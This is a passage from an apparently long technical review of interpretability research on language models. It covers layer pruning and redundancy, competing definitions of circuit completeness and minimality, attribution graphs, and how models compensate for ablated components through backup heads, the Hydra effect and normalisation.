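The second result leaves a gap in the argument because smooth refinement also gives an exponent near 1 if training is incomplete. When the smooth teacher's outputs were sharply peaked on a few answers, training was slow and the exponent was still near 1 at the end. Liu and colleagues consider smooth refinement unlikely to dominate in language models because it predicts an exponent of 3 once training has converged.

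They also say that no single regime fully explains how language models behave. The first and last layers look more like composition, and the groups they propose for the middle layers would be a weaker form of composition. Their angle measurements could easily miss a circuit like the one for indirect objects, because a few heads that pass a signal from layer 7 to layer 9 would barely affect the total rotation in either layer.

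Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this research to attention in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*. They trained simplified transformers on the second half of an induction head's job, finding the earlier token that matches the current one and copying the value attached to it. When a single token matched, one layer of ordinary softmax attention solved the task and further layers did not improve the result. When the model had to average the values of the two best matches, loss fell roughly as 1/L towards a floor, where L is the number of layers.

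In their main model, the final answer is the average of the layers' separate predictions. Let A be the average squared error of one layer, and let C be the average product of two different layers' errors, which measures how far they make the same mistakes. The loss is then

C + (A − C)/L

More layers reduce the second term, but not the first. An ensemble of any depth therefore keeps the errors that its members share.

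The result shows how attention layers could come to act as an ensemble, but the set-up makes composition almost impossible. The representations of the earlier tokens stay fixed from layer to layer, so no layer can build on another's changes to them. Peng, Liu and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/L scaling when they relaxed this restriction, though they caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models. Their task also starts with the first half of the induction mechanism already done. In a real transformer, an earlier layer must first add information about the previous token to each token's representation, because the copying step depends on it.

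### Why reasoning suffers more than recognition

Developers who want cheaper models sometimes permanently delete layers, a practice called layer pruning. Pruned models often do well on multiple-choice benchmarks, which has encouraged the view that many layers are redundant. But they tend to do worse on tests that make them write out their answers, which suggests that fewer layers are redundant than the multiple-choice results imply.

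Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. As they removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined slowly. But its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, was near zero once about a tenth of the layers were gone.

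They also varied how long the models could reason, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. An intact model gets better with more tokens. Qwen3-8B still did so with one layer missing, but with two or three missing, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra tokens barely helped. In s1.1-7B, removing just one layer did serious damage.

One of their pruning methods, ShortGPT, treats the layers that change the residual stream least as the most expendable and removes them. Yet removing these layers often left the models repeating the same passage over and over. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers with this repetition rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Fine-tuning the pruned models on worked solutions stopped almost all of the repetition but did not restore their accuracy. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn, almost every one mattered for AIME24.

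These comparisons use different questions for knowledge and reasoning, so the reasoning questions might simply be harder. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, avoided this problem by scoring the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave the listed answers, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that, on questions a model could answer in both formats before pruning, the pruned model could often still pick the right option but no longer generate the answer.

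Multiple choice is more forgiving than open generation because the right answer only has to beat a few alternatives. In open generation, it has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, and the model must get many tokens right in a row, so small errors build up. If a pruned model makes the same choice as the original 95% of the time, and the differences are independent, a 20-token answer will come out unchanged only about 36% of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless, but chains of reasoning run to thousands of tokens, which gives more chances for a harmful one. In tests on existing text, such as those of Lad and colleagues, the model predicts each token from the original text, so its mistakes don't accumulate.

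Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation, though. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B greatly reduced accuracy, even though there was no chain of reasoning in which errors could accumulate. In a longer problem about chickens, a pruned model planned the solution correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364.

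Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers from three models and tested them on maths, coding and summarisation. Particular layers were critical for maths or code, and some removals left a model unable to match brackets. Summaries mostly stayed as good as before. For a few layers, removal had little effect on any task.

Retraining only partly restored the lost abilities. After removing a quarter of the layers, Shrestha and colleagues retrained each model on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. With more general retraining, it kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks. If other paths had already been doing the same arithmetic, the model shouldn't have needed to relearn it.

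### What average performance can hide

An average over ordinary text is a very weak measure of any one behaviour. Suppose that one token in 10,000 completes a sentence like "John gave a drink to". A deletion that destroyed the model's ability to predict these tokens would lower its overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Most other tokens are also much easier to predict, as when a token is the second half of a common word.

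Garcia's results show how far individual cases can differ from the average. When layers 4 and 6 of GPT-2 Medium replaced each other, the average divergence was 0.042, which looks negligible, but the largest recorded divergence was 1.00, more than 20 times as high.

A test of the relevant behaviour can still miss a layer's contribution if it counts only right and wrong answers. In the indirect object task, reversing the signal about which name to avoid halved GPT-2 small's logit difference, but the model still favoured the right name on average. Counting correct answers could have made this important signal look almost irrelevant. A deletion may also seem harmless because other components compensate for it, which is known as self-repair. The test then measures how well the altered model performs rather than what the layer did in the intact model.

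Deletion can exaggerate a layer's importance too. Removing a layer is a zero ablation of everything in it, so some of the damage in the reasoning experiments may come from disrupting later layers rather than losing a specific step. But disruption alone doesn't easily explain why the same deletion can ruin arithmetic and leave summarisation intact.

### How far the first two premises hold

The first premise is true of most single middle layers when performance is measured by next-token prediction on ordinary text or by multiple-choice questions. It is false for the first layer, and often false for tasks that need exact calculation or long chains of reasoning.

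The second premise, that this tolerance shows many nearly independent paths, is unjustified. Averaging across similar layers would produce it, but so would layers that correct remaining errors, or specialised layers that ordinary text rarely needs. Separate evidence supports averaging in the middle layers and independence among the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, but Kim and Lim's results count against near-independence in general. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint term for groups of three neighbouring layers raised perplexity by a factor of 809, compared with 2.0 for a random change of the same size. Most plausibly, groups of layers share some of the work, and particular behaviours also depend on specific steps.

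The amount of redundancy has to be determined separately for each behaviour. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could still look up the value for a given key almost perfectly when any one layer after the first few was removed. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, removing any one of certain attention heads in the last layer lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 percentage points.

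## What it means for a circuit to be complete

The argument's fourth premise is that a circuit is incomplete if it omits redundant routes to the same behaviour. Whether this is true depends on what "complete" means. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a circuit can have one without the others.

### Faithfulness and the removal test

Let M be the full model, C a circuit, and F the average score on the behaviour, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The simpler tests need four scores:

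- F(M), with nothing ablated
- F(C), with everything outside the circuit ablated
- F(M\C), with the circuit ablated and everything else running
- F(∅), with everything ablated

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, combine these into two fractions:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M\C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

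Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit can produce on its own. Completeness, in this usage, is the share that the rest of the model can produce without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. "Removal test" is a less confusing name for completeness in this sense.

Arora and colleagues applied both measures to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must choose "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both. Their baseline ablates only the MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running in every condition, just as the MLPs do in the indirect object experiments.

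Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also remove the circuit, but they measure how far the model's predictions then move from the original ones, with higher scores being better. A large change can also mean that the removal damaged the model in general, so they also report task accuracy.

### The subset test

Wang and colleagues' own definition of completeness is stricter. For every set K of components inside the circuit, the gap

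|F(C\K) − F(M\K)|

should be small. In other words, if an experimenter removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, both should change alike. If the model copes much better than the circuit, it must be using something that the circuit lacks.

Two choices of K give the simpler tests. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that if K is empty, the gap is |F(C) − F(M)|, which measures faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, the gap is |F(∅) − F(M\C)|, which is the removal test.

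Testing the removal of only part of a circuit matters when an alternative route shares a step with the circuit. Suppose a model gives the right answer if component S works and at least one of A and B works, and a researcher proposes the circuit {S, A}. This circuit is perfectly faithful, and it passes the removal test because B can do nothing without S. But removing only A breaks the circuit, while the full model still works through S and B. The indirect object circuit would have this structure if the Backup Name Mover Heads rely on the same S-Inhibition Heads as the Name Movers. A paper that reports only faithfulness and the removal test could miss such a backup.

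Checking every subset is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 of them, or about 67 million. Chen, Yang and colleagues use the removal test because a small sample of subsets may give an unreliable result.

Niels and Iván also object that the subset test only removes components from the circuit, so researchers can't tell from a bad result what to add. A circuit can even fail because it contains too much. In one of their examples, component A does the whole task, while a second component always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1, so those two cancel. The circuit made of A and the +1 component fails the test, but it passes if the +1 component is deleted.

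They also note that a circuit must contain every backup to count as complete, and they see arguments for and against this requirement. Backups seem unnecessary for describing how the intact model produces its answer, since they are idle at the time, but they are needed to predict what happens when someone disables the circuit.

### How the indirect object circuit scored

With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues describe this as 87% of the model's performance, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that such figures depend heavily on how researchers set up the ablation.

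Wang and colleagues then chose sets for the subset test in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, they removed whole classes such as all the Name Mover Heads, and they searched for bad cases by building up a set one head at a time. The random sets and the whole classes gave only small gaps. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The paper lists four of the sets from this search:

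| Heads removed | Classes |
|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8, 2.2 | Two Name Movers, two Induction Heads, one Previous Token Head |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | One Name Mover, both Negative Name Movers, one S-Inhibition Head, one Induction Head, one Previous Token Head |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | One Negative Name Mover, one Induction Head, both Previous Token Heads |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | One Name Mover, both Negative Name Movers, one Backup Name Mover, one Duplicate Token Head, one Induction Head, one Previous Token Head |

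Random sampling unsurprisingly missed these, because they contain only four to seven heads. A random subset of the 26 heads contains 13 on average, and only about 1.4% of all subsets have seven or fewer. The search considered only ten randomly chosen heads at each step, so the true worst gap may be larger than 3.09.

Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets, because they mix heads from different classes. Each of the four includes at least one Induction Head and at least one Previous Token Head. The full model may have a way to detect the repeated name that is missing from the circuit, but the list alone is not enough to tell.

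A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness is weak evidence of completeness. The simpler circuit had only 13 heads, with no Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's. Yet removing random sets or whole classes of heads exposed large gaps between the simpler circuit and the model. The full circuit's 13 additional heads made it more complete but slightly less faithful. Under the head-by-head search, both circuits had similarly large gaps.

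### Minimality

The full model, treated as its own circuit, would pass every test described so far but explain nothing. Researchers therefore also want a circuit to be minimal, meaning it contains nothing irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues require that, for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components for which

|F(C\(K ∪ {v})) − F(C\K)|

is large. So v must make a difference at least when some of the other components are missing. This wording protects redundant parts. If either A or B is enough for the behaviour, removing A from the circuit {A, B} changes nothing, but removing A when B is already gone does.

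All 26 heads met this standard, though Wang and colleagues set the threshold at only 1% of the model's logit difference. For example, removing backup head 9.0 after the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The definition uses the absolute size of the change, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. Removing Name Mover 9.6 after heads 9.9 and 10.0 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

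*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four strengths of minimality. Its example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 both output x1, v4 and v5 both output 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and v6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. Because v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 is always 0, the network's output always equals x2.

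| Strength | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two components it doesn't need. Removing either v2 or v3 breaks it, but removing both does not.

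The stronger forms of minimality conflict with completeness. The smallest circuit, v1, leaves out four components whose outputs vary with the input. When either A or B is enough, Hadad and colleagues' local minimality rules out the circuit {A, B}, because removing either one leaves a circuit that still works. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit will tend to discard the alternatives that a complete circuit should include.

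### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The usual methods for finding circuits add to this problem. They mostly rely on noising, which corrupts parts of a normal run and checks what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda showed that noising and denoising find different components when the components combine through AND or OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each component contributes separately to a sum.

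If A and B are 1 when they work and 0 when they don't, an AND gate outputs A × B, an OR gate outputs A + B − A × B, and an ADDER gate outputs A + B.

| Gate | Noising: corrupt one part, both others intact | Denoising: restore one part, the other still corrupted | Direction that finds every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls to 0 | Output stays at 0 | Noising |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises to 1 | Denoising |
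| ADDER | Output falls by that part's share | Output rises by that part's share | Either |

Some methods test connections one at a time and permanently drop those that seem unnecessary. At an OR gate with inputs A and B both active, corrupting A doesn't change the output, so the method drops A. Corrupting B then does change the output, because A is already gone, so the method keeps B. Testing B first would have kept A instead. Faster methods estimate each effect from a gradient and can miss both inputs. The gate's output can be written as A + B − A × B, whose slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is zero when B is 1.

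Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore use both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They checked this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, and the AND connections usually from components with different functions.

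They also used the combined method to build circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections for three tasks and compared them with noising-only circuits of the same size. Removing the combined circuits reduced the model's performance more, so they left fewer alternative pathways outside the circuit. But the two kinds were about equally faithful, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer either.

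It remains unclear how common OR gates are. The classification depends on cut-offs. For instance, if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The proportions also depend on the search method. One method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDER connections.

### Four small models

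Four imaginary models show which omissions each test can detect. The intact model always outputs 1, ablation sets a part to 0, and F(∅) is 0. A complete circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 in the last two columns.

| Model | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Left after removal | Largest subset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A or B | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) A and B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (c) Ten parts worth 0.1 each | Eight of the parts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
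| (d) A main part worth 1, plus two worth +0.3 and −0.3 | The main part | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Model (a) is a small version of the two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. A faithfulness test does not detect that B was left out, but removing A reveals it, because B still produces the full output. The subset test with K = {A} also reveals it.

Model (b) is an AND gate, so the results are reversed. Noising finds both parts, and denoising them one at a time finds neither. The circuit {A} passes the removal test even though it is useless on its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one connection from each OR gate, and that the smallest circuit that does best on the removal test needs only one from each AND gate. Each test can therefore miss connections that the other detects.

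Model (c) is the simplest form of an ensemble. The circuit contributes 0.8 to the score, and the two missing parts contribute 0.2 independently of it. Removing any three parts of the circuit lowers its score to 0.5 and the model's to 0.7, so the gap stays at 0.2, as it does for any other set of circuit parts. In general, if the circuit and the rest of the model contribute to the score independently, F(M\K) − F(C\K) equals the contribution of the rest of the model for every K, so the subset test gives no information beyond faithfulness.

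If the components missing from the indirect object circuit only added their own fixed contributions, every set would have given a gap of 0.46. The largest gap was 3.09, so the rest of the model's contribution must depend on the state of the circuit. A few missing members of an additive ensemble therefore can't explain why the circuit is incomplete.

The result for model (c) also depends on the measure. If an output above 0.5 counts as correct and the researcher reports only accuracy, the circuit of eight has perfect faithfulness. It also passes the removal test, because the two parts outside it fail completely on their own. Measured this way, an ADDER gate behaves much like an OR gate, since any six parts are as good as ten. The subset test would still find the omission. If the same three parts are removed from both, the circuit outputs 0.5 and fails, while the full model outputs 0.7 and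 succeeds.

In model (d), the circuit passes all three tests even though it is missing two active parts. The contributions of these parts cancel, and the tests remove either the whole complement or none of it, so they never remove one part without the other. Removing only the +0.3 part would lower the output to 0.7 and reveal its effect.

Whether this omission matters depends on why the parts cancel. Niels and Iván treat their similar pair, +1 and −1, as something a good circuit should leave out, which is reasonable if the two always cancel. But if the two parts respond to different features of the input, they might cancel on the test sentences and not elsewhere. GPT-2 small contains components that oppose each other, such as the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers. A single part's effects can also cancel across inputs. Because F is an average, a missing part that adds 0.3 on half the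 sentences and subtracts 0.3 on the other half would pass the same tests.

These models weaken the link between ensembles and incomplete circuits. If many layers make small contributions to a behaviour that add up, a circuit that omits some of them will have low faithfulness, at least on a continuous measure such as the logit difference. Researchers routinely check faithfulness. Faithfulness tests can miss omitted components that are OR-type alternatives, where any one is enough, or whose effects cancel out. A model's tolerance of deleted layers doesn't show that a particular behaviour involves either kind.

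### Accounting for every contribution

Researchers who study attribution use "completeness" in another sense. An attribution method gives every component a share of the credit for an output, and the method is complete if the shares add up to the whole. Arora and colleagues use the word this way for a method that conserves total credit from layer to layer.

Measuring each part's importance by removing it doesn't have this property. In model (a), removing either part changes nothing, so the two effects add up to 0. In model (b), removing either part eliminates the full output, so they add up to 2. The effects add up to 1 only in additive models such as (c) and (d).

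Arora and colleagues correct for this with a "half rule", which halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values. For the product A × B in model (b), the uncorrected method gives each part a credit of 1, and the half rule gives each 0.5. The total is then right, but the shares are partly a convention. They don't show that losing either part would destroy the whole output.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version of this kind of accounting. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs using features, few of which are active on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph then shows, for a single prompt, how strongly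 the input tokens and active features influence each other and the model's output.

The transcoder is imperfect, so the graph also needs error nodes, which represent the difference between the true MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstructions (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. With them included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, by construction. How much of that output comes from nodes that researchers can interpret remains an open question.

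Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. To compute them, they take the absolute value of every connection and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. A later paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), applies the scores to conversations. It defines replacement as the fraction of paths from input to output that "proceed entirely through feature nodes". It defines completeness as the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output.

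The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph, starting at the output, ends at an input token rather than an error node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen in proportion to its weight, and it stops when it reaches a node with no inputs. Every step is another chance to hit an error node, so long paths lower this score much more than they lower completeness.

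With a cross-layer transcoder, a representative prompt on an 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Simpler transcoders, in which each feature contributes to only one layer, had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the simpler ones. If each step has an 80% chance of avoiding an error, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them all about 60% of the time. If the chance is 78%, a path of 3.7 steps does so about 40% of the time.

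The graphs that people read are smaller. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors. On a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the 55-node graph produced by the default setting had a completeness of 0.70. Their simplified diagrams show only some of these nodes. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score such a selection, by counting only features that belong to one of its labelled groups.

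The scores use absolute values, so they can detect omissions that the ablation tests miss. If the two cancelling parts of model (d) were separate error nodes, completeness would be 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.63, even though the main part alone gives the right output.

But a graph can score high and still omit part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended to those tokens. In their example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". In the indirect object task, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend. A graph of this kind would leave out that step, and its completeness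 score would not fall.

The scores also describe the model only as it runs on one prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the graph's underlying model and the real one responded similarly in the next layer, but the differences grew in later layers. Error nodes keep their original values after the change, while the corresponding parts of the real model might not. A graph can therefore account for most of an output and still wrongly predict the effect of removing one of its features.

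## How models compensate when a component is removed

A circuit and the full model can respond differently to the same ablation because removing one component may change what later components do. Some researchers think the later components are backups that take over the lost function, which would give the model a second route to the behaviour. Others think they normally counteract the removed component and have less to counteract once it is gone, which would not provide a second route.

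### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads while checking whether they had missed any copies of the Name Mover Heads. When they ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affect the logits and selected the eight with the largest effect.

In the intact model, these eight backup heads do different things. Four closely resemble Name Movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

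Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found the same pattern on their own set of sentences. Ablating the three Name Movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If the heads worked independently, the ratio would be about 1.

They also proved that tests on the intact model can miss a backup, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component unrelated to the task. Their method therefore ablates each head with and without the Name Movers present, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows when the Name Movers are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model.

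The backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers, not to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked backups roughly halved its incompleteness score, from 0.47 to 0.24.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout caused the compensation in GPT-2. But *The Hydra Effect* reports similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout.

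The experiment used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer. In their main examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

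Late MLP layers also responded to the ablation. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the ablated layer was no longer raising it. When the researchers ablated layers around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

To see why it matters which response occurs, suppose a simple model has output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is a later component that can respond to x.

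- If f always equals −x, it erases the signal. The output is 0 whether or not an experimenter sets x to 0.
- If f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, it is a backup. The output is u either way.

Ablating x has no effect in either case, but only the backup provides another route to the answer.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. Their measure starts from a head's direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. They define

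self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

If the paths were an ensemble of independent members, removing one would leave the others unchanged. The output would change only by the removed path's direct contribution, so self-repair would be zero, apart from an effect of normalisation. Self-repair may therefore be evidence that a behaviour has routes outside the circuit, but it is evidence against those routes being independent.

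Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head. They concluded that no single mechanism or simple rule was likely to explain self-repair.

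They were less worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if ablation understates their importance. Partial repair is more likely to cause mistakes about borderline components.

### Normalisation and erasure

Some self-repair happens without any head or MLP responding. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the vector's length. A head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it usually shortens the vector. The new scale S′ is then smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no later components, Rushing and Nanda derive

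change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

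Erasure accounts for another part of the measured self-repair. Suppose component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Deleting P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. The formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over P's function.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small numbers of neurons. In one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

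Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair into parts that add up to the total. They used the indirect object task in GPT-2 XL and ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The model made up for 0.97 of the lost logit difference:

- 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict and now lowered it less.
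- 0.51 was the net change in all the other heads and MLPs.
- The remaining 0.14 came from normalisation.

The 0.51 also includes the effect of an MLP erasing less of the signal, so backups don't account for all of it. Still, reduced copy suppression explains only a third of the repair in this model.

Gupta and colleagues also found much less repair in larger models. When they removed heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5, Pythia-410M compensated for the whole loss, but Pythia-12B compensated for only about a quarter. Pythia-410M had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B. The near-complete compensation in GPT-2 small may therefore not generalize to larger models, at least on this task.

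### Preemption and witnesses

Philosophers of causation use the term "preemption" for cases in which a backup hides the importance of the actual cause. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so testing only whether the outcome depends on Suzy's throw would show no effect.

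Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a solution from this literature. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw made the difference. The fact held fixed is called a "witness". In a language model, the witnesses are components downstream of the ablated ones. The experimenter holds them at their values from the original run, which prevents them from compensating.

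Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this to the indirect object circuit. When they scored each group of heads by ordinary noising, the backups looked more important than the Name Movers (0.74 versus 0.14). When they used witnesses, the Name Movers looked more important than the backups (1.16 versus 0.60).

The heads' positions help explain the misleading ordinary scores. Most of the backups are in later layers than Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, so they can respond when those two heads are missing, but 9.6 and 9.9 can't respond to the loss of a later head. The backups, as a group, also seem to be active in the intact model, since removing them weakens the behaviour even though the Name Movers are still there.

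Holding components fixed as witnesses can also hide real effects. If an experimenter held every later component fixed, only a head's direct effect would remain. The S-Inhibition Heads would then seem almost useless, because they work by changing where the Name Movers attend. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many sets of witnesses.

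Testing every combination of heads and witnesses would take too long, so the discovery method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads are worth testing. It gives each head a chance of selection, patches the selected heads together, and adjusts the chances to favour sets whose removal does more damage. The sets start large so that a head and its backup can be selected together, then shrink as training continues. For GPT-2 small, they shrink from 20 heads to one by default.

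Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured "kill", "net" and faithfulness. Kill is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, so higher is better. Net subtracts the average damage to other tasks. The averages below give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Kill | Net | Faithfulness |
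|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| EAP, which estimates effects from gradients | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching heads one at a time, even though the simpler method ignores preemption. Its lead with task-specific settings comes partly from picking the best of many runs. It has a clearer advantage in speed on large models, taking 14 to 16 minutes rather than 97 on the slowest Llama task.

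Witnesses helped less than the Name Mover example might suggest. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved the net score but lowered the other two. Witnesses can show which heads produced the behavior in a known circuit, but so far they have not helped researchers much in finding new circuits.

### Compensation as a standing opposition

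*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation occurs when opposition already active in the intact model eases off, not when components take over after damage. Ordinary ablation can't easily distinguish these explanations, because a backup component that switches on and an opposing component that eases off both contribute more afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the strength of a signal in steps.

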